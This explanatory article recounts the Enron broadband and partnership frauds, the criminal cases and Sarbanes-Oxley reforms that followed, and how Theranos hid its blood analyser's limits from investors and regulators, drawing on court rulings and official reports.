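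Kevin Howard, the unit's finance chief, admitted part of this in 2009. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Kevin Howard* reports that he had told nCube its role was only a "bridge mechanism" to get EBS into the next quarter. From those talks, nCube understood that it would not lose money and that a third party would buy it out within months. Howard learned that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, would probably reject the accounting if it knew nCube planned to leave so soon, and he deliberately did not tell the auditor.

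The SEC's version goes further, alleging that Howard and Michael Krautz, a senior accountant, promised nCube its money back plus a fixed profit of $100,000 to $200,000. Krautz allegedly said that nobody could write the guarantee down because that would "blow the accounting treatment". The SEC also alleges that Enron gave CIBC an oral guarantee, and quotes a June 2001 email in which a CIBC banker described years of "trust me" deals with Enron that had never lost the bank money. In the Justice Department's summary, Howard's admissions concern nCube, not CIBC. A jury acquitted Krautz.

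According to one allegation, EBS needed Blockbuster's consent to transfer the contract to any company that Enron did not control, and Blockbuster refused. EBS's lawyers allegedly decided they could transfer it anyway, because Krautz had told them that Enron would control the joint venture. But the auditors could approve the profits only if Enron did not control the venture.

The contract required EBS to sign up four regional telephone companies by December 2000. EBS failed, which gave Blockbuster the right to leave. According to the SEC, EBS negotiated an extension to March, largely to protect the Braveheart deal. On 21 December, the day before that deal closed, a lawyer noted in a memo that the contract would probably end within two months. The companies publicly ended the contract on 9 March 2001, in the same quarter for which Enron reported the second instalment of $58 million.

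The Braveheart team allegedly joked about the deal at that year's Christmas party. Their slides cast the Andersen auditors as the Grinch and mentioned set-top boxes that had caught fire in tests. The general counsel then ordered staff to destroy all copies.

Thomsen (2003), in *Regarding Fraud, Insider Trading Charges Relating to Enron's Broadband Subsidiary*, argued for the SEC that Braveheart filled "an earnings hole" that the earlier false statements had created. That fits the order of events. Enron had told investors that the network was finished, so they expected income from it. When it produced hardly any, EBS had to explain why or find the income elsewhere. Rice testified that he had called the deal "one more hit of crack cocaine" in a conversation with Hannon, and had hoped it would be the last. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

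### What happened to the seven defendants

Prosecutors criminally charged the same seven people the SEC had sued. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Rex Shelby and Joseph Hirko* and its related case summaries give the final outcomes.

| Defendant | Role at EBS | Final criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Rice | Chief executive from June 2000 | Pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2004; 27 months in prison |
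| Kevin Hannon | Chief operating officer | Pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2004; 24 months in prison |
| Joseph Hirko | Chief executive until mid-2000 | Pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud in 2008; 16 months in prison |
| Rex Shelby | Head of engineering | Pleaded guilty to one count of insider trading in 2010; two years' probation |
| Kevin Howard | Finance chief | Pleaded guilty to one count of falsifying records in 2009; one year's probation |
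| Scott Yeager | Strategist | Acquitted on all counts |
| Michael Krautz | Senior accountant | Acquitted on all counts at the second trial |

Rice and Hannon agreed to testify for the government, and the other five went on trial together in 2005. After about three months of evidence, the jury acquitted on some counts and could not agree on the rest. Prosecutors then split the case into three narrower ones.

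The first jury acquitted Yeager of fraud but deadlocked on insider trading, and prosecutors wanted to try him again on the undecided charges. An appeals court read the acquittals to mean that Yeager had no inside information contradicting what Enron told the public, and without such information there could be no insider trading. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that a deadlock on some charges does not weaken an acquittal on others. The appeals court then ordered his acquittal on every remaining count, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Scott Yeager*.

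Howard and Krautz were retried in May 2006, on Braveheart alone. The jury convicted Howard on all five counts and acquitted Krautz of the same charges. But prosecutors had relied partly on the theory that Howard deprived Enron of his "honest services", a kind of fraud in which an employee betrays the employer. Three months later, in another Enron case, the appeals court held that this theory does not apply to an employee pursuing a goal set by the company, and Howard had been helping Enron meet its earnings target.

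Prosecutors conceded four of Kevin Howard's five convictions, and the trial judge threw out all five in January 2007. *United States of America v. Kevin Howard* (Davis, 2008) upheld that decision on appeal, without finding that Braveheart was genuine. The jury instructions had allowed jurors to convict Howard on the remaining count, falsifying records, for what his alleged fellow conspirators did. Nobody could tell whether the jury had relied on the flawed conspiracy charge.

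Howard then pleaded guilty to the records charge in June 2009. He received a year of probation, including nine months of home confinement, and a $25,000 fine. That same month, Hirko settled the SEC's civil case without admitting or denying its allegations. SEC (2009) reported that he would pay a $1 million penalty, on top of the $7 million he had agreed to forfeit in the criminal case, and could never again serve as an officer or director of a public company.

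## Enron's partnerships, auditor and board, and the collapse of 2001

By the time Enron used Project Braveheart to improve one business's results, it had spent years using separate legal entities to keep debt and losses out of the whole group's accounts. In October 2000, managers told directors that affiliates outside the company's balance sheet held about $27 billion of its $60 billion in assets, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

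New power plants and networks cost Enron a great deal at the start and earned little for years. Borrowing more would have endangered its credit rating, and its energy-trading business depended on a good one. Selling new shares would have spread the same profit over more shares. Enron therefore looked for outside investors in separate entities that could borrow instead.

*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which Enron's board commissioned in October 2001, gives the fullest account of the worst deals. William Powers and Raymond Troubh joined the board only after the scandal broke. Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee while it approved some of the deals, so he took no part in judging the directors. The investigators could not compel anyone to talk, and finance chief Andrew Fastow refused to answer most of their questions, so the report is better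 evidence of where the money went than of what people intended.

### Chewco and the 3% rule

As with Braveheart, the rules of the time let Enron keep an SPE off its books only if outsiders controlled it, put up at least 3% of its capital and left that money at risk until the deal ended. Otherwise Enron had to consolidate the SPE, adding its assets, debts and results to Enron's own.

In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out the California state pension fund, its partner in an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron needed a new partner at once, or it would have to put JEDI's debts on its own balance sheet. Fastow proposed to run the replacement, which he named Chewco. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders, so Michael Kopper, a member of his staff whose job was too junior to require disclosure, ran Chewco instead.

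Chewco needed $383 million. It got $240 million as a loan from Barclays, which Enron guaranteed, and $132 million as an advance from JEDI itself. The remaining amount, about $11.5 million or almost exactly 3% of the total, had to come from an independent investor, but nobody could find one. Instead, Kopper put in $125,000, and Barclays lent the other $11.4 million under documents that labeled the interest "yield", so that the bank could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity.

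Such wording was not unusual then. But Barclays also insisted on $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI supplied. Barclays could not lose money it held as a deposit, so at most $4.9 million was at risk, or 1.3% of the total, and Chewco failed the test on the day the deal closed. Because JEDI's accounting treatment depended on Chewco's, Enron should have reported another $711 million of debt for 1997.

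Powers and colleagues could not establish whether the flaw in Chewco's structure came from carelessness or self-interest. Enron had every reason to get the structure right, but Kopper had his own reasons to close the deal. When Enron bought out Chewco in 2001, on terms Kopper apparently negotiated with Fastow, he and a friend received more than $10 million on their original investment of $125,000.

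JEDI also held 12 million Enron shares, and Enron counted part of the rise in their value as income, although accounting rules generally forbid a company to count gains on its own shares as income. According to Andersen's working papers, the gain was $126 million in the first quarter of 2000. When the shares fell a year later, Enron left its $90 million portion of the loss out of its accounts.

### The partnerships run by the finance chief

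In 1999 Fastow set up two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, named after the initials of his wife and children. Banks and other institutions supplied most of the money. Fastow managed both partnerships while he remained Enron's finance chief, and they did business almost entirely with Enron. In at least thirteen deals, the negotiators on both sides reported to him.

Some of these deals were sales. Near the end of two quarters in 1999, Enron moved seven assets off its balance sheet by selling stakes in them to the partnerships, and it booked a profit on some of the sales. It later bought back five of the seven, some within months. The partnerships made money every time, even on assets that seemed to have lost value. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron had promised in advance to protect the partnerships against loss in three of the sales, which would make those sales closer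 to loans. They acknowledged that some of the repurchases may have had innocent explanations.

LJM1 began as a way to hedge Enron's shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had paid $10 million for the shares, and by mid-1999 they were worth about $300 million. Because Enron marked them to market, it had already reported the gain as profit and would have to report a loss if the price fell. In a hedge, somebody else agrees to bear such a loss in exchange for a fee. Enron gave some of its own shares to an SPE backed by LJM1, and the SPE promised to cover any fall in the value of the Rhythms shares. If it had to pay, it would pay mostly with the Enron shares.

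Enron ended that arrangement in 2000 on terms very generous to the other side. Fastow had invited Kopper and four other employees to share in the proceeds. The Fastow family foundation put in $25,000 and received $4.5 million about two months later. Two of the employees each put in $5,800 and received $1 million.

### Hedging with Enron's own shares

The Raptors were four SPEs that repeated the Rhythms idea on a much larger scale, from April 2000. Enron built the first one as follows:

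1. LJM2 invested $30 million, to meet the 3% rule.
2. Enron contributed its own shares, and rights to more of them, with a market value of about $537 million. It recorded them at 35% less because the Raptor could not sell them for three years. In return, the Raptor gave Enron an IOU for $400 million.
3. Enron paid the Raptor $41 million for an option that would gain value only if Enron's share price fell. The Raptor then paid $41 million to LJM2.
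4. The Raptor promised to cover falls in the value of Enron's investments.

The third step makes little commercial sense except as a way to pay LJM2. No hedging could begin until LJM2 had its money back with a large profit, under an understanding that was left out of the contracts. On paper, LJM2's $30 million was still at risk, but Fastow told its investors that the Raptors were "divested investments".

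A simplified example with invented figures shows the flaw. A Raptor holds 10 million Enron shares trading at $60, worth $600 million, and owes Enron $400 million on the IOU. Ignoring LJM2's small stake, that leaves $200 million to cover losses.

| Fall in Enron's investments | Enron's share price | Value of the Raptor's shares | Left after the IOU | Loss Enron must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $60 | $600 million | $200 million | None |
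| $150 million | $50 | $500 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| $300 million | $40 | $400 million | Nothing | $300 million |
| $300 million | $30 | $300 million | Minus $100 million | $400 million |

When Enron's share price holds, Enron reports no loss, but the $150 million that covers the loss comes from shares Enron itself supplied. A bank that had sold a real hedge would have paid from its own funds, whatever Enron's shares were worth. When Enron's shares fall along with the investment, the Raptor can cover less of the loss just when Enron needs it to. In the last row, the hedge leaves Enron worse off than having no hedge, because the Raptor also cannot repay the whole IOU.

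Many of Enron's investments were in technology and energy companies that lost value from late 2000, and Enron's own shares later fell too. The third Raptor was the most fragile because it held shares in New Power, the company whose shares it was meant to hedge. New Power's shares closed at $27 on their first day of trading in October 2000 and were below $10 by mid-November.

Enron and LJM2 agreed many of the first Raptor's hedges around mid-September 2000 but dated them all 3 August, the day shares in Avici Systems, one of Enron's largest technology holdings, reached their highest price ever, $162.50. The shares had fallen to $95 by the end of September, and the earlier date let Enron offset almost $75 million of losses. Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why anyone chose 3 August. LJM2 had little reason to object because it had already been repaid.

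By March 2001, two of the Raptors were $504 million short of what they owed Enron. Enron let the stronger Raptors support the weaker ones and promised them more of its own shares, which cut the loss it recorded on the Raptors that quarter to $36.6 million. Without the Raptors, Enron's pre-tax earnings over the five quarters to September 2001 would have been $429 million instead of $1.5 billion. Both figures exclude the cost of winding up the Raptors.

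Senior employees told the investigators that Jeffrey Skilling, who had become chief executive that February, called the repair one of the company's highest priorities and personally thanked an accountant for it. Skilling said he knew of it only in general terms. His spokeswoman said he "was not involved in any improprieties", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

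### What the directors knew

Enron's directors were well qualified to spot the trouble. The chairman of the audit committee was an accounting professor and a former dean of Stanford's business school. Each director received about $350,000 in cash and shares in 2000, more than twice the average for directors of large American companies.

Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a business that dealt with the company, unless the chief executive found that it would do no harm. Kenneth Lay, then chief executive, approved an exception for Fastow and asked the board to ratify it. The directors ratified it on 28 June 1999, in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a share split, a power plant and a new corporate jet. They approved two more exceptions over the next sixteen months.

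Enron's directors relied on controls to keep the partnership deals fair. Senior managers were supposed to approve every transaction, and the audit committee was to review them once a year. Each review took 15 to 30 minutes, and the committee looked at a list that described every deal in a few words. Its members never asked for any approval sheets. The list for 2000 named four Raptors, though the board had approved only three, and nobody asked about the fourth.

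In October 2000 the finance committee also asked for a review of Fastow's earnings from the partnerships. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, twice asked Enron's pay department for the outside income of all senior officers. To avoid gossip, he did not name Fastow. He got no answer and dropped the matter. A year later, after press reports, he and another director called Fastow. Fastow said he had made $45 million, and LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes.

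The directors had also heard warnings about the accounting. According to an Andersen partner's lawyer, the auditors told the audit committee in February 1999 that some of Enron's practices were "at the edge". When the finance committee considered the first Raptor in May 2000, the company secretary wrote on the presentation: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." This meant that Enron would still bear the losses but would not have to show them in its profit and loss account.

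All thirteen directors interviewed by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations rejected the finding that they had failed in their duties. They said they had reasonably relied on Enron's managers, auditors and lawyers. One testified that management did not "tell the truth". Winokur called being a director a "part-time job" and said nobody could blame the board for problems that others had hidden from it.

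The directors had a point about some of the deals. Managers did not bring the New Power Raptor to the board for approval or tell it about the March 2001 rescue. Fastow hid Kopper's part in Chewco and greatly understated the partnerships' profits. But the directors knew that Fastow acted for both Enron and the partnerships, that Enron's own shares supported the Raptors, and how much of the company was kept off its balance sheet. Their defence is weakest on Fastow's pay, because they had identified the right question but let it go unanswered for a year.

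### Why Arthur Andersen signed

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved Enron's accounts every year, although some of its own staff were appalled by the partnerships. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, an accounting specialist at the firm, wrote that Fastow's plan had "conflicts galore" and asked why any sane director would approve it. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, replied that he "really couldn't agree more". He said he had made Andersen's acceptance conditional on approval by Enron's chief executive and board.

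The directors later said that Andersen's approval had reassured them. Andersen had also treated the board's approval as a safeguard, and neither stopped a plan that the auditors privately thought was terrible.

Andersen had money at stake as well. In 2000 it earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. It charged $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals alone, so its auditors were checking structures that Andersen had helped design. In February 2001 fourteen senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and described Enron's mark-to-market earnings as "intelligent gambling", but decided to keep the company. A week later Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen would give Enron a clean opinion.

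Andersen's internal checks also seem to have failed. In December 2000 Enron had the four Raptors guarantee one another for 45 days to avoid reporting a year-end loss. Andersen's Houston team wrote in a memo that it had consulted two partners in Chicago. An amended version from October 2001 added that those partners had said the guarantee was not a permissible way to avoid the loss.

Andersen had a better excuse on Chewco. Its chief executive testified that the firm knew about the $11.4 million from a bank but not about the cash held as security. The investigators could not confirm or disprove this because Andersen refused to let its staff speak to them and showed them only some of its papers.

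### Lawyers, banks, analysts and rating agencies

Enron's main outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, drew up Chewco's legal documents in about 48 hours. It also prepared the letter that allowed the $6.6 million to go into the reserve accounts. Later it helped write the disclosures about the partnerships in Enron's filings, which did not make clear what the partnerships were for or how much Fastow earned from them. Troubh and Winokur concluded that the firm should have been more critical of the disclosures, but did not blame it for the accounting, which was not its field. Powers, whose law school received donations from the firm, left the judgement of its work to them.

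In September 2000 Stuart Zisman, an Enron lawyer, warned that most of the investments going into the first Raptor were bad and that people might think Enron was "cooking" its books. When his superiors asked him about it, he said he did not know whether anyone had picked only bad assets, but that he was worried about possible misuse. They took no further action.

The banks earned fees and interest on the deals, and guarantees or Enron shares often protected their money. Merrill Lynch raised funds for LJM2 and invested in it. In December 1999, Merrill also bought an interest in electricity barges off Nigeria, which helped Enron meet its profit target. Six months later, LJM2 took over the interest. Prosecutors argued that Enron had secretly promised to get Merrill out of the investment. A jury convicted four Merrill executives in 2004, but an appeals court threw out their fraud and conspiracy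 convictions in 2006.

Most analysts who followed Enron were still recommending its shares in October 2001. Many worked for banks that wanted Enron's business, and the analysts could not examine the partnerships' finances. When analysts visited Enron's retail energy division in 1998, the company filled the office with staff from other departments and told them to look busy.

The rating agencies could ask Enron for information that the public never saw, but they kept its debt at investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy. They later told Congress that the company had misled them. Enron had chosen many of its structures because they improved the ratios the agencies used.

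### From a sceptical article to bankruptcy

Enron's published filings contained enough to make a careful outsider suspicious. On 20 September 2000 Jonathan Weil reported in the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal that outsiders could not check the assumptions behind energy companies' mark-to-market profits. James Chanos, a short seller, read the article and then Enron's annual report. He noticed that insiders were selling their shares heavily, and that Enron's broadband unit seemed to be thriving while the rest of the broadband industry struggled. He began betting against Enron's shares in November.

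Chanos suggested that Bethany McLean, a reporter at Fortune, read the same report. In her article of 5 March 2001, "Is Enron Overpriced?", she asked how the company made its money. Fastow told her that Enron did not want anyone to know where it was making money. In April an investor complained on a conference call that Enron had published its earnings without a balance sheet, and Skilling called him an "asshole".

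Skilling resigned on 14 August after six months as chief executive, citing personal reasons. Lay took the job back and told analysts there were no accounting issues. The next day Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, sent Lay an anonymous letter warning that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She met him a week later and urged him not to use Vinson & Elkins to investigate, since the firm had worked on the deals. Lay used it anyway, and on 15 October the firm advised that the facts did not justify a wider investigation.

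On 16 October Enron announced that ending the Raptors had reduced its earnings by $544 million after tax. On a call with analysts that day, Lay also mentioned a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, the value left for shareholders after debts. Most of the cut came from a basic error. Enron had counted IOUs from the Raptors as payment for shares it had given them.

The Wall Street Journal then reported on Fastow's profits. Enron disclosed an SEC inquiry on 22 October and put Fastow on leave two days later. On 8 November it said it would restate its accounts back to 1997, mainly because of Chewco.

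| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | $628 million |

Enron would still have been profitable in all four years on these figures. But traders and lenders no longer believed its accounts, and a trading company cannot operate for long without credit. Dynegy, a smaller Houston rival, had agreed to buy Enron but withdrew on 28 November, when the rating agencies cut Enron's debt to junk. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

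The partnerships set off the panic, but they may not have been Enron's largest financial problem. Some of its businesses had been worth much less than it claimed. In April 2002 Enron said that it might have to write down its assets by as much as $24 billion, far more than the roughly $1 billion in losses that the Raptors had hidden. Powers and colleagues did not investigate the causes of the bankruptcy.

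Enron's shares peaked at $90.75 in August 2000 and were worth less than $1 by the end of November 2001. Thousands of employees lost their jobs, along with retirement savings they had invested in the company. Shareholders eventually recovered about $7.2 billion through a lawsuit, most of it from banks.

### Convictions and reversals

Prosecutors first indicted Fastow on 78 charges. He pleaded guilty to two counts of conspiracy in January 2004, gave up $23.8 million and agreed to testify. The deal allowed for ten years in prison, but the judge gave him six. Kopper, the treasurer Ben Glisan and the chief accountant Richard Causey also pleaded guilty and went to prison.

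A jury convicted Skilling in May 2006 of conspiracy, securities fraud, lying to auditors and one count of insider trading, and acquitted him of nine other insider-trading counts. His sentence was 24 years and four months. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that "honest services" fraud, one of the theories behind the conspiracy charge, covers only bribes and kickbacks, and Skilling had taken neither. An appeals court upheld his convictions anyway, because it found that the jury would have convicted him without that theory. In 2013 a judge cut the sentence to 14 years, under an agreement in which Skilling gave up further appeals and about $42 million went to victims.

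The same jury convicted Lay on all six counts against him, and a judge convicted him on four more in a separate case about his personal bank loans. Lay died in July 2006, before sentencing. The court then erased his convictions, as courts in that region usually did when a defendant died before an appeal.

As the SEC began asking questions in October 2001, Andersen's staff shredded large quantities of Enron papers and deleted thousands of emails. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had lost nearly all its clients and staff. The ruling concerned the shredding and did not address whether Andersen's audits of Enron were sound.

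### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after another huge accounting fraud, this one at the telecoms company WorldCom. Several of the act's rules address specific failures at Enron.

| What happened at Enron | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Skilling said he had no duty to approve the LJM deals | The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify each quarterly and annual report |
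| Managers left approval sheets unsigned or never completed them | Management must assess the company's financial controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor must give its own opinion |
| Andersen earned more from other work than from the audit | Auditors may not provide most kinds of consulting to companies they audit |
| The audit committee relied on managers and Andersen with few questions | Independent directors on the audit committee must hire, pay and oversee the auditor |
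| Rival firms checked one another's audit work | A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects audit firms and can punish them |

The old system, in which rival accounting firms checked each other's work, was weak. Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen's work in late 2001 and gave its Houston office extra attention, but the review did not cover Enron.

Certification makes it harder for an executive to plead ignorance, and knowingly signing a false certificate can bring up to ten years in prison, or twenty if wilful. But in 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under this rule, even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. The rules on controls might have done more at Enron, because an auditor testing those controls would have had to look for the missing signatures.

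The Act left the 3% test in place, but in 2003 the body that sets American accounting standards replaced it with a rule based on who would bear most of an entity's expected losses. Enron would have borne most of the Raptors' expected losses, so under the new rule it would have had to consolidate them however much LJM2 had put in.

Sarbanes-Oxley's certification and audit rules apply to companies that sell securities to the public. A start-up that raises all its money privately can avoid nearly all of these rules, however large it becomes.

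## What Theranos's blood analyser could do and how the gap was hidden

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, one such start-up, in California in 2003 and raised its money privately. She claimed that its small machine could run the full range of laboratory blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip, more accurately than an ordinary laboratory using tubes of blood from a vein. In September 2013 Theranos began testing customers of Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain. Around the same time, Holmes approved a Wall Street Journal article which stated that the company's devices "automate and miniaturize more than 1,000 laboratory tests".

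Theranos used only one machine of its own on patients, the Edison, which ran just twelve kinds of test. The company ran its other tests on machines bought from other manufacturers. These facts come from the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), which upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president. The United States Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023) describes the laboratory in more detail, but it presents the prosecutors' side of Holmes's appeal.

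### Why a few drops are hard to test

For an ordinary blood test, a nurse draws blood from a vein into one or more tubes, each holding several millilitres. Theranos collected finger-prick blood in a "nanotainer", a capsule about half an inch tall that held a couple of drops, or perhaps 100 microlitres (a tenth of a millilitre). Roughly half of blood is cells, and many tests use only the liquid around them, so ten such tests would share about 50 microlitres, or 5 each, with nothing left to repeat a failed test.

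Blood from a finger also differs from blood from a vein. Squeezing the fingertip dilutes the sample with fluid from the surrounding tissue and can burst red blood cells, which spill their contents into the liquid. Adam Rosendorff, who directed Theranos's clinical laboratory in 2013 and 2014, testified that cells burst more often in the company's finger-prick samples than in vein samples, and that this interfered with the results. Red cells hold more than twenty times as much potassium as the liquid around them, so if one cell in a hundred bursts, the measured potassium level rises by about a fifth. Even the reading for haemoglobin, a very common measurement, depends on where the blood came from and which device measured it, according to *Blood draw site and analytic device influence hemoglobin measurements*.

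The hardest part was fitting everything into one box. Holmes wanted her most ambitious device, the miniLab, to handle four types of test, according to McGinn (2022), in *Startup Ethics*, a study of Theranos's scientists and engineers that draws heavily on the journalist John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* and on trial testimony. Each type works differently:

- Immunoassays use antibodies that stick to one particular substance, such as a hormone or vitamin D.
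- General chemistry tests mix the sample with chemicals that react with substances such as sugar or cholesterol.
- Haematology tests count and measure the blood cells, so the cells have to arrive whole.
- DNA tests copy a stretch of genetic material many times, until there is enough to detect.

A large laboratory has separate machines for these four jobs. The miniLab had to divide a few drops of blood among all of them, prepare each portion differently and keep one process from interfering with another.

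Finger-prick testing can work well for a small number of tests. In *Universal capillary screening for chronic autoimmune, metabolic and cardiovascular diseases*, researchers used it to measure blood sugar and fats and look for certain antibodies in about 1,500 people. Portable devices gave complete sugar and fat results for 90% of them, and only five people needed blood drawn from a vein. But one prick provided enough blood for every measurement in only 47% of people. The rest needed at least two, even though the study ran far fewer tests than Theranos advertised.

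### The Edison, the miniLab and the machines Theranos bought

Holmes's first idea was a wearable patch that would test a patient's blood and adjust the dose of a drug. Theranos replaced it with a series of prototypes, beginning with the Theranos 1.0 and several versions of the Edison. In the early years, the engineers tested the hardware and the chemists tested the chemistry, but nobody tested the whole system. Aaron Moore, an engineer who worried about this, tried out the Edison with its lancets and small syringes. A pilot study for the drug company Pfizer assumed that older patients would operate it at home every day without mistakes, but Moore concluded that this was naive.

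Ian Gibbons, a biochemist, led or co-led the chemistry group from 2005 to 2010. His data suggested that tests were rarely as accurate inside the company's devices as they were on the laboratory bench. This helps explain how Theranos could develop 300 tests for small samples but run only twelve on the Edison.

The Edison could do only immunoassays, so it could not have counted blood cells or measured cholesterol even if it had worked perfectly. The broader claims depended on the miniLab and a related device, the 4.0 or 4S, neither of which ever tested a patient's sample. On appeal, Holmes argued that Gibbons had told her in 2010 that the 4.0 could run any test. Prosecutors replied that Gibbons's slides from the time read "4.0 will be capable", which is a forecast. One of Holmes's witnesses agreed that even in 2016 it would have been inaccurate to say that a Theranos device could run about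 200 tests.

Theranos launched at Walgreens anyway. Holmes had promised to start by September 2013, and Walgreens had made its next payment depend on it. Surekha Gangakhedkar, who managed the development of the tests, testified that the Edison was still having problems days before the launch. According to the United States Attorney's Office, Theranos had not validated any patient test on any version of its device by the launch date, meaning it had not shown that any test was accurate and consistent enough to use. Gangakhedkar asked for a delay, but Holmes replied that she had made a promise to the customer and didn't have much choice. Gangakhedkar resigned, and Theranos used the Edison because the miniLab was even less ready.

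From then on, a patient's blood could go to three kinds of machine. Finger-prick samples went either to the Edison or to commercial analysers that Theranos had altered to accept small, diluted samples. Other tests ran on unaltered commercial analysers. Erika Cheung, who tested patient samples in the laboratory from October 2013 to April 2014, testified that the unaltered machines handled the vast majority of the testing.

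Theranos's website promised "no big needles" and described drawing blood from a vein as uncommon, but customers could see that it happened often. The company kept telling Walgreens that fewer than 10% of patients would need a vein draw, but the figure never fell below 40%. Theranos had stopped using the Edison altogether by July 2015, yet that October Holmes said on live television that every test the laboratory offered could run on the company's own device.

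### How dilution magnifies an error

The commercial analysers needed more liquid than a finger-prick supplied, so Theranos diluted the samples. Laboratories often dilute blood, but they use procedures tested for the specific machine and substance. Theranos had not properly validated its procedures.

An example with invented figures shows the risk. An analyser needs 100 microlitres, and its readings can be off by 2 units in either direction. The patient's true level is 100 units. The laboratory has only 20 microlitres, so it adds 80 microlitres of fluid, measures the mixture and multiplies the result by five.

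| Step | Undiluted sample | Sample diluted five times |
|---|---|---|
| Level in the machine | 100 | 20 |
| Reading, if the machine is off by up to 2 | 98 to 102 | 18 to 22 |
| Result for the patient | 98 to 102 | 90 to 110 |
| Result if the 20 microlitres was also up to 5% too much or too little | Not applicable | 85 to 115 |

The possible error has grown from 2% to 15%. If doctors treat anyone whose level is below 90, this healthy patient might now get a drug they don't need.

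Most of the error that dilution adds comes from multiplying the result back up, which enlarges the machine's error along with the patient's level. Dilution would not worsen an error that was always the same percentage of the measured level, such as 2%. But a diluted sample can also fall below the lowest level at which the manufacturer has tested the machine, where its usual error may no longer apply. A laboratory can reduce random errors by averaging repeated tests, but each repeat uses more of the already scarce blood.

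### Demonstrations on a machine that tested nothing

Theranos invited investors and other important guests to watch its device test their blood. Employees testified that they put each guest in a room with an Edison or a miniLab and led the guest to believe it was analysing the sample. According to the Ninth Circuit, the machine was running a "null protocol", a program that did no test, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines. In August 2013, the month before the launch, Walgreens executives saw a demonstration in which a commercial machine tested their blood while they looked at a Theranos device.

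The trick was persuasive because the results could be accurate. A guest who compared them with a family doctor's results might find that they matched and conclude that the analyser worked. Apple also staged its first iPhone demonstration carefully, but the phone on stage actually played the music.

Holmes and Balwani also gave false explanations when a customer's experience contradicted their claims. When the managing partner of PFM, an investment fund, had blood drawn from a vein for a Theranos test at Walgreens, they said the test had still run on the company's own device. In 2014 Holmes told a Fortune reporter that Theranos did not buy analysers from other companies, and then sent the published article to investors.

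### Deleted readings and official samples

Before testing patients, laboratory staff check a machine by running a quality-control sample that contains a known amount of the substance being measured. At Theranos, the machine passed if its result fell within two standard deviations of the known value, where the standard deviation measures how widely results normally scatter. A machine that works properly fails this check about one time in twenty by chance. Cheung estimated that the Edisons failed about one time in four, and thought switching to another Edison would not solve the problem.

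An Edison that failed its check was not supposed to test patients' samples. According to McGinn, Cheung once had an order for a vitamin D test, but the Edison failed its check twice. An employee from the research laboratory deleted two readings as outliers, ran the patient's sample and sent out the result. Cheung testified that this happened often, and that Theranos had no definition of an outlier and nobody responsible for deciding what counted as one.

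Suppose a control sample has a true level of 30 and the machine passes if its average is between 27 and 33. Six readings come out at 28, 29, 31, 32, 41 and 43. They average 34, so the machine fails. If someone deletes the last two, the average matches the true level exactly and the machine passes. But it is just as likely as before to make errors that large, including on patients' samples.

Tyler Shultz, who worked on immunoassays at the company, found similar problems in its validation reports. A test is usually considered precise if repeated measurements of one sample vary by less than 10%. Shultz saw reports in which the company claimed to meet this standard, although the laboratory's data showed otherwise. In one experiment on a syphilis test, the Edison detected 65% of the infected samples on the first run and 80% on the second, but the company reported 95%.

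An outside check called proficiency testing should have caught errors that the laboratory missed or hid. Three times a year, an accredited agency sends each clinical laboratory samples whose contents only the agency knows. The laboratory must test them with the equipment it normally uses for patients, and the agency compares the laboratory's results with those of similar laboratories.

Theranos's laboratory directors had some of these samples tested on both the Edison and commercial machines. The results differed substantially, especially for vitamin D, yet Theranos reported only those from the commercial machines, even for tests that it often ran on the Edison for patients. The Edison was difficult to check because no other laboratory used it, so the agency had no similar results to compare. That was a reason to ask the regulator for another way to check the device, but Theranos concealed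 the need for one by sending in another machine's results. Shultz described the practice to an official in New York State without naming Theranos, and the official called it "a form of PT cheating".

When regulators visited in 2013, Holmes led them along a route that included only other companies' machines, according to the United States Attorney's Office.

### What the federal inspectors found

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories, inspected Theranos unannounced in September 2015, returned two months later and sent the company a 121-page report in January 2016. BioPharma Dive reported that, besides failed quality checks, inspectors found badly stored samples, incomplete records, unqualified staff and a failure to tell patients and doctors about flawed results. Theranos's devices had often missed the company's own accuracy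 requirements, including on a test to help detect cancer, according to a Wall Street Journal summary in KFF Health News' *CMS Report On Theranos Details Lack Of Quality Control*.

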